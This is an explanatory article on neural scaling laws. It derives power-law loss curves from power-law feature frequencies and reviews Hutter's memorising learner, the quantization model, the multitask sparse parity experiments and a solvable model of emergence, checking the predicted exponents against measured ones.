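# Power-law feature frequencies as an explanation of neural scaling laws

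## Scaling laws, features and how often features occur

Neural scaling laws are empirical regularities that relate a neural network's error to the resources used to build it. Over wide ranges, the error falls roughly as a power of the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the number of training samples D, or the number of training steps S. One explanation attributes this to the data. Text and images contain a very large number of separate things to learn, a few of them common and most of them rare, and the explanation holds that their frequencies also follow a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) points out that an established explanation would be useful because knowing what sets the exponents might show how far they can be raised. The same paper directly challenges the data-based explanation by reporting a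 power-law loss for networks trained on data that contain no power law.

### Test loss and its floor

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss is called the cross-entropy and is measured in nats. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 nats, and if it gave one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. A model that assigns equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257, a common size in early work, has a loss of 10.8 nats on every token. The test loss is the average loss over text that the model did not see in training.

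No model can bring the test loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable from what precedes it. The words "my sister's name is" admit many continuations, and a perfect predictor could do no better than spread its probability over them in the right proportions. The usual formula, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives as its definition of a scaling law, therefore has two parts:

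L(x) = L∞ + A·x^(−a)

Here x stands for N, D or S, L∞ is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and a is the exponent. The difference L − L∞ is the reducible loss. Taking logarithms gives ln(L − L∞) = ln A − a·ln x, which is a straight line of slope −a on logarithmic axes. Each doubling of x multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor, 2^(−a), whether x goes from one million to two million or from one billion to two billion. The line may not continue forever, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model, with different slopes in different regimes.

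Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported the best-known early exponents in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out the embedding tables, which turn tokens into vectors) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. With ample data, the loss fell as N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. With a large model and limited data, it fell as D^(−0.095), where D is the number of tokens. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and doubling the data multiplies it by 0.94. If the same power laws held, halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters or about 1,500 times as much data.

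The two numbers are now mostly of historical interest, and later fits to language models, including the Chinchilla fits, gave different ones. The difference is partly due to the floor, L∞. Kaplan and colleagues noted that L∞ must be positive, since natural language has some entropy, but they saw no sign that their models were approaching it and fitted the total loss without subtracting a floor. If the true law is L = L∞ + A·x^(−a), the slope of the total loss on a log-log plot is −a·(L − L∞)/L, so when the floor makes up half of the loss, the apparent exponent is half the true one. Barkeshli and colleagues report that leaving out the floor can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two in practice.

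The same caution applies to training time. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss as the sum of a term in model size N and a term in training steps S, with S adjusted to the number of steps that very large batches would need. The exponent in S was about 0.76. This isn't directly comparable with the exponent of 0.076 for model size, which describes the total loss, because the term in N sets a floor for a model of a given size and 0.76 describes only how the loss above that floor falls.

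### Zipf's law and the weight of the tail

Word counts are the most familiar example of frequencies that follow a power law. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The law is named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, though the French stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup noticed the pattern earlier. In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. From the count for "the", Zipf's law predicts about 35,000 occurrences of the second word and 23,300 of the third, which is noticeably too low for the third.

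Zipf's law is an approximation in larger collections too. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three exact versions of the law on 31,075 texts, and the best of the three was statistically compatible with about 40% of them. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* (2018) reports that in the Gutenberg corpus of books, common words follow a slope near one, while very infrequent words follow a second slope steeper than two. An explanation of scaling that depends on ever rarer things therefore can't assume that the slope for common ones still applies. Words are also only one kind of thing a language model has to learn, though they are the easiest to count.

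The general form lets the exponent vary. Rank the features of a dataset from most to least common, and let p_k be the use frequency of the k-th, the fraction of samples on which it matters. In language modelling a sample is one token together with the text before it. The power law is then

p_k = k^(−(1+α)) / ζ(1+α), or p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)),

where ζ(1+α), the Riemann zeta function, is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to one. Adding up to one presupposes that each sample depends on a single feature, an idealisation to which the word "monogenic" refers. The tail parameter α must be positive if the list is endless. Zipf's original law corresponds to α = 0, for which the sum diverges, so it can hold only for a finite vocabulary.

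What matters for loss is less the frequency of any one rare feature than the tail mass, the total frequency of everything beyond rank n. Replacing the sum by an integral gives

p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ n^(−α) / (α·ζ(1+α)).

The tail mass falls with exponent α rather than 1+α because the tail contains many features, and their number partly makes up for their rarity. The tail mass beyond rank n is about n/α times as large as p_n. With α = 1, the thousand most common features cover all but 0.06% of uses. With α = 0.1, they cover only a little over half, and the features beyond the millionth still account for about 24%. When α is small, the rare features therefore matter a great deal together, even though hardly any of them matters much by itself. With α = 0.1, for example, the thousandth most common feature matters on only about one sample in 21,000.

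Research on scaling laws usually ranks features, as above. Research on dictionaries, which come up below, more often draws a histogram of how many features have each frequency. The two pictures carry the same information, and Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, gives the reason with words: exactly one word is at least as frequent as the most common word, exactly two are at least as frequent as the second, and so on. The rank of a word is therefore the number of words that are at least as frequent as it is. Solving p_k = C·k^(−(1+α)) for k gives the number of features with frequency f or higher:

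K(f) = (C/f)^(1/(1+α)) ∝ f^(−1/(1+α)).

Making the cut-off f ten times lower multiplies the number of features counted, K(f), by about 8 when α = 0.1 but only by about 3 when α = 1. The histogram is the rate at which K(f) changes with f, so it falls as f^(−β) with β = 1 + 1/(1+α), which is 2 for Zipf's law. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues write β = 1 + 1/α because they use α for the whole rank exponent, which is 1+α here. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) goes in the other direction, starting from a histogram with exponent β and recovering a rank law with exponent 1/(β − 1), which equals 1+α.

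The conversion is this simple only for power laws. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) explains that for other distributions, the curve has a different shape in a rank plot than in a histogram, and departures from the law appear in different places. For example, a shortage of rare items bends the right-hand end of a rank plot and the left-hand end of a histogram. Because counts are whole numbers, the equivalence is also only approximate for things that occur only a few times.

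Slopes read off such plots may also be unreliable. Newman generated a million random numbers from a power law with a histogram exponent of 2.5 and fitted a straight line to the log-log histogram. The fit gave an exponent of 2.26, with a stated error of 0.02, whereas a maximum-likelihood formula applied to the same numbers gave 2.500. He also points out that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve, can look like a power law over several orders of magnitude.

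### Features, quanta and atoms

So far, "feature" has meant anything that can be common or rare. The word also has three narrower meanings that are easy to confuse, and a frequency law that holds for features in one sense may not hold in the others.

Strictly, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, the lists of numbers its layers compute while producing an answer. For example, a feature could be that a passage is in French or that a bracket is still open.

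In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "quantum" for an indivisible module that gives a network a basic skill, such as retrieving a fact or carrying out an algorithm. They assume that a network has either learned a given quantum or not. Continuing a numbered list correctly is a plausible example. Such a skill may draw on several features, such as the last number and the layout of the list, and one feature may be used in many skills. Quanta remain a hypothesis, and nobody has counted them in a language model.

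An atom is one direction in a dictionary that a researcher has fitted to a network's activations as a measuring tool. It may match a feature, cover part of one, blend several, or match nothing of interest. Its frequency is the fraction of tokens on which it is active, which can be counted directly, whereas the use frequency of a quantum has to be inferred.

Researchers need such an instrument because of superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. In a simple model, each feature i has its own direction v_i of length one, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength s_i. A layer with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in magnitude, compared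 with 1 for identical directions. Projecting the activation onto v_j then gives s_j plus some interference, the sum of s_i·(v_i·v_j) over the other active features. When few features are active at once, the interference stays small, so a network can represent many rare features with a modest loss of accuracy. However, a single neuron, or a single coordinate of the activation, then generally responds to a mixture of unrelated features, which makes it hard to interpret.

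A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary model trained to undo the mixing. It takes an activation x, computes a non-negative coefficient z_i for each of M atoms, and reconstructs x as the sum of the atoms weighted by their coefficients, usually plus a constant. M is normally much larger than the dimension of x. Training on a large number T of activations adjusts the atoms to make the squared reconstruction error small while keeping most coefficients at zero, either by penalizing their sum or by keeping only the few largest. Researchers hope that atoms that can reconstruct each activation with so few nonzero coefficients will correspond to the network's own features. A rare atom is one that is active on very few tokens. The SAE's reconstruction error differs from the test loss of the network under study, and each depends on scale in its own way.

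### Smooth loss, sudden abilities

The loss curves of Kaplan and colleagues are smooth over more than six orders of magnitude, but particular abilities often improve abruptly. Accuracy on an arithmetic task, for example, may stay near chance through several increases in model size and then rise sharply within a single increase. Michaud and colleagues set out to reconcile these two observations. The average loss does not show which ability will emerge next, and sudden improvements in individual abilities do not by themselves imply any particular loss curve.

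Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring method. If a task requires five correct tokens in a row, raising the chance of getting each one right from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the pass rate from 3% to 59%, even though the loss per token declines steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues, whom Michaud and colleagues cite, have argued that reported emergent abilities are artefacts of this kind. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) makes a similar point about older research on learning, where a pass mark turns an exponential curve into an S-shaped one.

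If at least some of the jumps are real, the curve's smoothness is easier to explain than its particular shape, because the average of enough small jumps at different times looks smooth whatever causes them. In Novikov's model, a learner that masters situations as it meets them improves exponentially when all situations are equally common, but language models do not improve exponentially.

Michaud and colleagues propose that networks learn discrete quanta roughly in order of how often they are used, and that these frequencies follow a power law. Each increase in scale then adds rarer quanta, and the many small drops in loss average out to a power-law decline.

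## How a power-law tail of frequencies gives a power-law loss

The arithmetic behind this proposal predates it and does not depend on neural networks. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest learner whose error could fall as a power of the number of samples, with any exponent. For a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters, standard theory gives an exponent of 1/2 or 1, depending on the loss function, but the reported exponents for large networks are below 1/2. Hutter conjectured that an explanation requires data of unbounded complexity, so that a learner never runs out of new things to learn.

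### A learner that only memorises

In Hutter's model, each sample consists of a single feature and a label, and a feature always has the same label. An example is sorting words into classes, where each word belongs to exactly one class. A sample contains the k-th feature with probability p_k. The learner stores every feature-label pair it receives, so it predicts the label correctly for any feature it has stored and makes an error on any new one.

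After D training samples, the k-th feature is still missing from the store with probability (1 − p_k)^D, and the next sample contains it with probability p_k. Adding up over all features gives the expected error:

E(D) = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^D

The learner has no adjustable settings, so the shape of this curve depends only on the frequencies. Suppose first that all m features are equally common. Then E(D) = (1 − 1/m)^D, which is approximately e^(−D/m). With a thousand features, the error is 37% after 1,000 samples, 0.7% after 5,000 and less than 0.005% after 10,000. On logarithmic axes, this curve falls more and more steeply, unlike the straight lines of scaling laws.

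Suppose the frequencies follow p_k = C·k^(−(1+α)), with C = 1/ζ(1+α). Features with frequencies well above 1/D have almost certainly appeared in the data, and most of those well below 1/D have not. The boundary, where p_k = 1/D, lies at a rank proportional to D^(1/(1+α)). The error is roughly the total frequency of the features beyond that rank. This total falls as the rank to the power −α, so the error falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

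An exact version takes only a few more lines, and Novikov gives a compact one. For small p_k, (1 − p_k)^D is close to e^(−D·p_k). Replace the sum by an integral over k, and then change the variable to u = D·p_k, the number of times one would expect to see the k-th feature in the training data. For large D the result is

E(D) ≈ [C^(1/(1+α)) / (1+α)] · Γ(α/(1+α)) · D^(−α/(1+α)).

The Gamma function Γ comes from an integral over u that no longer contains D, so it affects only the height of the curve. Ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 3.2 when α = 1 (an exponent of 0.5), but by a factor of only 1.2 when α = 0.1 (an exponent of 0.091). Hutter fitted power laws to the expected error for both values of α and recovered nearly these exponents, except at very small D.

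Each feature's contribution to the error decays exponentially, at a rate equal to the feature's frequency. The total error follows a power law because rarer features account for more of the remaining error as the contributions of common features shrink, and an infinite list of features always includes rarer ones.

A straight line on a log-log plot of error against D is weak evidence for a power law in the data. Hutter shows that the error still falls as a power of D, with exponent 1, when the frequencies fall exponentially with rank. If they fall even faster, the error keeps returning to about 1/D as D grows, provided there are infinitely many features. In this model, an exponent well below 1 indicates a heavy tail.

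The list of features also has to be long enough for the power law to continue as D grows. Hutter computed the learning curve for the first 20,469 words of a book from the Calgary Corpus, a collection of files for testing data compression. More than half of the distinct words occur only once. The curve is close to a power law at moderate D but later falls exponentially, because a finite text has a rarest word and the learner eventually sees it.

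The clean contrast between exponential and power-law curves depends partly on noise-free labels. If the same feature can come with different labels, the learner has to estimate how often each label occurs, and for squared loss the error in that estimate falls only as 1/D. Equally common features then give a curve that falls as 1/D. With power-law frequencies, the term D^(−α/(1+α)) remains and eventually dominates, because α/(1+α) is always below 1 and so the term falls more slowly than 1/D.

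Novikov reports that researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work had independently arrived at the exponent α/(1+α), using the situations a worker meets in place of features. Neither version includes generalisation. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", since a network can answer correctly on inputs it has never seen. The analysis would still nearly apply if someone could divide all inputs into fixed cells in advance and the learner treated everything in a cell alike. Hutter thought it more plausible that the division would change as data accumulated, which would alter the exponent.

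### Three hypotheses and a sum

Michaud and colleagues in effect propose such a fixed division, based on the skill that a prediction requires. They hypothesize that performance depends on which discrete quanta a network has learned, that well-trained networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which quanta are used follow a power law. Under the first two hypotheses, the number of quanta a network has learned, n, is enough to determine its performance.

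The loss follows by addition. Suppose that each sample uses exactly one quantum, and that its loss is ℓ₀ before the network learns that quantum and ℓ₁ afterwards. A network that has learned the n most common quanta has an average loss of

L_n = ℓ₁·(p_1 + … + p_n) + ℓ₀·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)
= ℓ₁ + (ℓ₀ − ℓ₁)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

The bracket in the second line is the tail mass beyond rank n, which is approximately n^(−α)/(α·ζ(1+α)). Hence

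L_n − L∞ ≈ [(ℓ₀ − ℓ₁) / (α·ζ(1+α))] · n^(−α), with L∞ = ℓ₁.

The floor is the loss that remains on a sample after the network has learned everything relevant to it. The formula also gives the size of the individual jumps. Learning one more quantum removes about α/n of the remaining reducible loss, or only 0.05% for α = 0.5 and n = 1,000.

An endless list is again an idealisation, and it introduces more error when α is small. If the list stops at rank K, the tail mass is proportional to n^(−α) − K^(−α). If α = 0.083 and the network has learned a thousandth of the list, the loss above the true floor falls with a local exponent of about 0.19, more than twice α. Fitting a power law with an adjustable floor would recover the exponent 0.083, because the fitted floor absorbs the constant K^(−α), but it would place the floor too low.

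### Parameters, data and training steps

Nobody can set the number of quanta, n, directly, so the hypotheses need a link between n and the resources used in training. Michaud and colleagues suggest one for each resource, assuming the others are plentiful.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, c. A network with N parameters then has room for n ≈ N/c quanta, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α), where the exponent α is the tail parameter.

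When a network trains on a fixed dataset for many epochs, the number of examples of each quantum in the data limits what it can learn. Suppose the network needs τ examples to learn a quantum. Among D samples, about D·p_k use the k-th quantum, so the last quantum it learns, the n-th, satisfies D·p_n = τ. Solving for n gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)). The reducible loss is proportional to n^(−α), so it falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). Hutter's memorising learner is the special case τ = 1.

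The data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent because rarer quanta need more data to learn but, by assumption, no more parameters. Learning the n-th quantum requires a number of samples proportional to n^(1+α), and most of those samples use quanta that the network has already learned.

In a single pass over a very large dataset, the limit may be how fast the network learns. Each training step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on a small batch of samples. If only a fraction p_k of the samples use a quantum, the average push towards learning it is plausibly proportional to p_k, and the time to learn it proportional to 1/p_k. If the first quantum takes S₁ steps, the n-th takes S₁·n^(1+α). After S steps the network has therefore learned n = (S/S₁)^(1/(1+α)) quanta, and the reducible loss falls as S^(−α/(1+α)). The exponent is the same as for data, but the obstacle here is slow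 convergence rather than missing information. The assumption about time is the least secure of the three, and trained networks depart from it.

To divide the reducible loss by r, a network must learn r^(1/α) times as many quanta. The data must grow by a factor of r^((1+α)/α), which is r times larger. With α = 0.5, cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes 100 times as many quanta, and therefore 100 times as many parameters, but 1,000 times as much data.

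Language models appear to have a much smaller α. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 on Pythia, a family of openly available language models of different sizes. If that is α, the data exponent would be 0.083/1.083, or 0.077. The two exponents are almost equal, but halving the reducible loss would take about 4,200 times as many quanta and about 8,500 times as much data.

Both exponents come from the same α, so the predicted relation between them can be tested without counting quanta. The data exponent a_D should equal a_N/(1 + a_N), where a_N is the parameter exponent, so a_D should always be smaller than a_N. Kaplan and colleagues' early fits gave the opposite order, with 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, though those fits left out the loss floor.

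### Why a threshold of many examples matters

Doubling the threshold τ doubles the data needed for a given loss but does not change any exponent. The threshold also affects how closely the order of learning follows frequency, and the second hypothesis relies on that order.

If one quantum is twice as common as another and the network needs only one example to learn each, it learns the rarer one first a third of the time. If it needs ten examples of each, this happens only about 6% of the time, and if it needs 100, less than once in a million. Chance affects the order less as the threshold rises because a count with an average of μ typically varies by about √μ, which is a shrinking fraction of μ as μ grows.

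Michaud and colleagues give this as an advantage over Hutter's model, whose learning curves are very noisy. Some of that noise instead comes from Hutter scoring the learner on one new sample at a time, as either right or wrong. When the expected error E is small, the standard deviation of such a score is about √E, which is much larger than E. Averaging over a large test set removes this noise whatever the threshold. The remaining noise comes from chance differences in which rare features appear in the training data, and a high threshold reduces it. Among networks that have learned the same number n of quanta, a high threshold makes the learned set closer to the n most common quanta.

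### Unequal gains and samples that need several quanta

The derivation assumes that every quantum has the same gain, ℓ₀ − ℓ₁. Michaud and colleagues work out two alternatives in an appendix. In one, learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the correct token by a fixed factor, regardless of its starting value. The gains are then still equal even though the starting losses differ, so the power law is unchanged.

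In the other alternative, learning a rarer quantum reduces the loss more on each token that depends on it. Before learning the quantum, the network predicts the relevant token from its overall frequency and has a loss of −ln p_k. Afterwards it predicts the token perfectly. The reducible loss is a sum of two terms, one proportional to n^(−α) and the other to n^(−α)·ln n. Michaud and colleagues conclude that for very large n the logarithm can be ignored and the loss is still approximately a power law with exponent α.

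That is right in the limit, but the number of quanta n may have to be very large before the slope is close to α. Their formula implies a local slope of α − 1/(r + ln n), where r = 1/α + ln ζ(1+α)/(1+α). For α = 0.5 and a million quanta, the slope is 0.44, which is reasonably close. For α = 0.083 and the same n, it is 0.048, little more than half of α. A measured exponent of 0.083 at this n would correspond to a tail parameter of about 0.125. The curve would still look straight over a few orders of magnitude, so a reader could not detect the difference from the plot alone.

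More generally, the loss depends on frequency multiplied by gain. If gains vary independently of rank, only their average matters. If they shrink with rank as k^(−δ), the loss falls as n^(−(α+δ)), and a curve of loss against n gives only the sum α+δ, not the two values separately. The third hypothesis could then be wrong about the frequency exponent by δ, and the loss would still follow a power law.

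The assumption that each sample uses one quantum is less realistic, but it is easier to drop if the quanta's effects on the loss add. Suppose a sample uses several quanta and each reduces its loss by a fixed amount, regardless of the others. The total loss is still a sum over quanta of frequency times gain. The frequencies no longer sum to one, but the tail sum and its exponent stay the same. Michaud and colleagues have this additive case in mind when they describe most tokens as polygenic.

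Loss can fall more slowly when samples need several quanta at once. Let t be the tail mass beyond rank n, and suppose a correct answer requires ten quanta drawn independently from the same distribution. The network then fails on a fraction 1 − (1 − t)^10 of samples. When t is tiny, this fraction is about 10t, so the exponent is still α. But with α = 0.083 and a million learned quanta, t is about 0.3, and the network fails on 97% of samples. With a billion learned quanta, it still fails on about 85%. Between these two points, the failure rate falls with an average exponent of 0.02. If much of language worked this way, small values of α would produce much flatter curves than the simple formula predicts.

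Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that quanta may depend on one another, so that a network has to learn some before others. Frequency alone would then not determine the order of learning, because a network could learn a common skill late if that skill builds on a rare one.

### A cutoff that moves through the tail

The remaining assumption is that all quanta take up equal capacity. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, relax it as part of a more general version of the argument. They call the units "patterns" and write the reducible loss as Σ p_k·q_k, where q_k is the fraction of the k-th pattern's loss that remains. It is 1 for a pattern the network has not begun to learn and 0 for one it has mastered, and it may take any value in between. They assume that a common pattern is never less well learned than a rarer one. Training then produces a cutoff at some rank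 k*, with mostly learned patterns on one side and mostly unlearned patterns on the other, and the reducible loss falls as (k*)^(−α). (They use α for the whole rank exponent, which is 1+α here.)

The scaling law for each resource now depends on how fast the cutoff k* grows with that resource. For data, k* grows as D^(1/(1+α)), as before, and requiring several examples per quantum instead of one doesn't change the exponent. For parameters, Zou and colleagues assume that k* grows as N^γ, where γ is at most 1 and describes how efficiently the architecture uses its parameters. The loss then falls as N^(−γα). If every quantum needs the same capacity, γ = 1. If rarer quanta need more, with capacity proportional to rank to the power δ, then γ = 1/(1+δ).

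For training steps, they assume the time needed to learn a pattern is proportional to p_k^(−β). Setting β = 1 gives the earlier rule, and a larger β makes rare patterns lag further behind common ones. The loss then falls as S^(−α/((1+α)β)). For deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear operations between them, Zou and colleagues derive a β of at least 2. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, a tenfold cut in the reducible loss takes a million times as many steps, compared with a thousand times as many when β = 1.

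They tested the scheme on a synthetic classification task with 1,000 tokens, whose frequencies they set themselves. With α = 0.5, the cutoff advanced with the amount of data as predicted. With model size it advanced as N^0.53, much more slowly than in proportion to N, and the dependence on steps implied a β of about 2.03. In that task, estimating the tail parameter from a loss curve in N would therefore give only about half the true value.

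The definition of the cutoff is stricter than the argument needs, and the data model in the same paper does not satisfy it. Zou and colleagues require the zone between learned and unlearned patterns to become negligibly narrow relative to k* as resources grow. But if one example is enough to learn a pattern, q_k is about e^(−D·p_k). With α = 0.5, the rank at which q_k reaches 0.9 is then nearly eight times the rank at which it reaches 0.1, and this ratio stays the same however large D becomes. Requiring 100 examples instead of one reduces the ratio to about 1.2. The exponent doesn't depend on a sharp boundary, as long as the zone keeps its shape on a logarithmic scale as it moves. Zou and colleagues prove a result of this kind for training steps, where the shape of the zone changes only the constant in front of the power law.

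When more than one resource is scarce, the loss is assumed to follow the tightest limit. For testing the theory, it matters more that γ can vary, because this removes the fixed relation between the parameter and data exponents. The figures of Kaplan and colleagues, which contradicted that relation, now fit. A data exponent a_D of 0.095 gives α = 0.105, and a parameter exponent a_N of 0.076 then requires γ = 0.72. Some value of γ will fit any pair of exponents in which a_N is no larger than a_D/(1 − a_D), so such agreement provides little support for the explanation unless someone measures γ or the frequencies independently.

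## Tests on tasks whose frequencies are known

Nobody has counted the quanta in natural text, so a loss curve could match the theory for the wrong reason. On an artificial task, an experimenter can set the frequencies and then check what the network learned and when. Michaud and colleagues designed such a task, called multitask sparse parity.

### Multitask sparse parity

Each input is a string of zeros and ones in two parts. The first part, the control bits, contains a single 1, whose position selects a subtask. The second part, the task bits, is random. Each subtask has its own fixed subset of the task bits, which the network has to learn. The label is the parity of the selected subtask's subset, which is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd.

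Suppose there are three subtasks and six task bits. The first subtask uses task bits 1, 2 and 3, and the second uses bits 1, 4 and 6. If the task bits are 101101, the control bits 010 select the second subtask, whose bits are 1, 1 and 1, so the label is 1. The control bits 100 select the first subtask, whose bits are 1, 0 and 1, so the label is 0.

In the parity task, a predictor that looks at only two of the three relevant bits does no better than guessing, because changing any one of the three reverses the label. Memorising doesn't help either, since 100 task bits allow about 10^30 different strings and a test string will almost never have appeared in training. Hutter's memorising learner would stay at chance, so a network that succeeds has found the rule.

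In the main experiment, Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks, each depending on three of 100 task bits, with α = 0.4. The most common subtask then accounts for about 35% of samples and the rarest for about one in 17,000. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. They varied the number of parameters by changing the width of this layer, and trained each network for 200,000 steps on fresh batches of 20,000 samples. They varied the amount of data by training a sufficiently wide network repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million samples, and recorded its performance when its test loss was lowest (early stopping).

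The loss on an individual subtask stays near chance level and then drops abruptly at a particular width, dataset size or training time. The drops come roughly in order of frequency, and the mean loss over all subtasks falls smoothly, approximately as a power law in each resource. The results are noisier for width than for data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the initial random weights may influence which subtasks a small network learns. The data runs all used the same random seed, so they could not show this variation.

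The experiment tests the hypothesis about the order of learning more strongly than the other two. Michaud and colleagues built the power law into the subtask frequencies, and their choice of parity makes all-or-nothing learning likely, but they did not set the order of learning. A narrow network could have learned an arbitrary selection of subtasks, but it mostly learned the common ones.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), a network can learn part of a task and improve on it later, which isn't possible with parity. When the frequencies fall steeply with rank, wider networks use some of their extra width to improve on the most common tasks instead of starting on rarer ones. Common tasks then take up more capacity than rare ones, contrary to the assumption that every quantum needs the same number of parameters. The subtasks of multitask sparse parity are also independent of one another.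 *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) removes this restriction in a variant where some samples combine several subtasks.

### Where the exponents miss

The exponents measured in the parity experiments often differ from the predicted ones. For training steps, the theory predicts α/(1+α), or 0.29 when α = 0.4, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. Cutting the loss tenfold takes about 3,200 times as many steps with the predicted exponent, but only about 170 times as many with the measured one.

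Part of the discrepancy comes from the time needed to learn rare subtasks. Michaud and colleagues counted a subtask as learned once its test loss fell below 0.1 bits, where guessing gives 1 bit. Learning time was proportional to p^(−0.81), whereas the theory assumes p^(−1). A subtask a thousand times rarer therefore took about 270 times as long to learn. Using the measured relationship in the derivation gives a step exponent of 0.4/(1.4 × 0.81), or about 0.35, which closes less than half of the gap.

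The rest of the gap may come from the small number of subtasks. With only 500, the loss falls faster than n^(−0.4), where n is the number learned. Together with the measured time law, this implies a local step exponent of about 0.44 when the network has learned ten subtasks and nearly 0.6 when it has learned fifty. This effect is large enough to explain the remaining gap, although Michaud and colleagues do not consider it when discussing the misfits.

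A finite list could also help explain the results for data. When α was small, the data exponent was substantially higher than α/(1+α). Michaud and colleagues suspect early stopping, because the test loss on a fixed dataset can start to rise while the network is still learning new subtasks. They therefore counted every subtask the network learned, including those learned after the stopping point. This number grew approximately as D^(1/(1+α)), as predicted.

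The number of subtasks learned is a more direct test of whether a network needs a certain number of examples of each subtask, because the loss also depends on how many subtasks remain on the list. With α = 0.1 and ten of 500 subtasks learned, the loss falls with n about three times as steeply as it would if the list were endless. The loss can therefore fall faster than the theory predicts even when the number of subtasks learned matches the theory.

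The parameter exponent is harder to explain. It was lower than α when α was small and higher than α when α was large. A finite list would raise the exponent in both cases, so something else must have lowered it when α was small. Michaud and colleagues suggest that model size affects both how much the network can hold and how well training works.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) gives some support to this suggestion. It repeats the task with different settings of Adam, the training method that Michaud and colleagues used. Adam scales each parameter's update according to a running average of its recent squared gradients, and making this average much shorter consistently lowered the parameter exponent. No setting produced exactly the paper's expected exponents for steps and parameters. The parameter exponent therefore depends on the optimizer as well as on α, even when the task's frequencies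 are known.

Michaud and colleagues also used the task to check their method for finding quanta in language models. For each sample, the method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, which shows how training on that sample would change them. It then clusters samples with similar gradients, on the assumption that they depend on the same quantum, and uses the size of each cluster to estimate that quantum's frequency. They applied the method to 10,000 samples that a network of width 500 had learned to answer almost perfectly. The true frequencies fell with rank as k^(−1.4), but the cluster sizes fell approximately as k^(−1.1). Estimating α from the cluster sizes would therefore give 0.1 instead of 0.4.

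### A solvable model of the same task

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive the predicted exponents from an explicit model of training. They replace the network with a sum in which each subtask has its own term:

f = a_1·b_1·g_1 + a_2·b_2·g_2 + …

Here g_k is the correct rule for the k-th subtask. It equals +1 or −1 on that subtask's samples, depending on the parity, and 0 on all others. The numbers a_k and b_k act like weights in two successive layers. All the rules are present from the start, so training only adjusts how strongly each contributes to the output.

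Let R_k = a_k·b_k be the strength of the k-th rule, with a target value of 1. Under squared loss, and with very small training steps and plentiful data, the strength changes at the rate

dR_k/dt = 2η·p_k·R_k·(1 − R_k),

where t is training time and η is the learning rate. The solution is an S-shaped curve. At first R_k is close to zero and grows slowly, because the update to each weight is proportional to the other weight. Growth speeds up as both weights increase, and it slows again as R_k approaches 1. A model with one weight per rule would have no initial plateau, since its strength would rise fastest at the beginning.

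Because the frequency p_k multiplies the whole rate, every subtask follows the same learning curve on a different time scale. A subtask half as common takes twice as long to learn, and the total loss falls with time as t^(−α/(1+α)). The model needs only one example of each subtask, so the data exponent is Hutter's, α/(1+α). For the parameter law, Nam and colleagues give the model only the N most common rules, so the exponent is α. The order of learning over time therefore follows from the training equation, but the order in the parameter law is assumed.

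The model also predicts how the loss falls with compute C, which Nam and colleagues define as N × t. The best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train just long enough to learn the N-th rule, which requires t ∝ N^(1+α). Compute then grows as N^(2+α), so the loss falls as C^(−α/(2+α)). With α = 0.4, cutting the loss tenfold takes a million times as much compute, with about 320 times as many parameters and 3,200 times as many steps.

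In a simulation with 50,000 rules and α = 0.1, the loss as a function of time deviated from the predicted power law. Correcting the formula for the finite number of rules brought it closer to the simulated curve.

A real network does not have the rules built in, so Nam and colleagues added a constant to the model for each resource. They fitted each constant on a network learning a single subtask, then used it unchanged to predict how another network would learn five subtasks. The five-subtask experiments used α = 0.6, 32 task bits and subsets of three.

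The fit for training time made the network learn 22 times as slowly as the original model. Each subtask needed about 800 examples, so with these frequencies the most common subtask needs a dataset of about 1,350 samples and the fifth most common needs about 17,700. Each subtask also needed about four hidden units. With these constants, the model predicted quite well when each of the five subtasks would emerge. Subtasks emerged with similar timing in a transformer, the type of network used for language models. With α = 0.9, the time the kth most common subtask took to reach 5% of its full strength grew as k^(1+α), in inverse proportion to its frequency.

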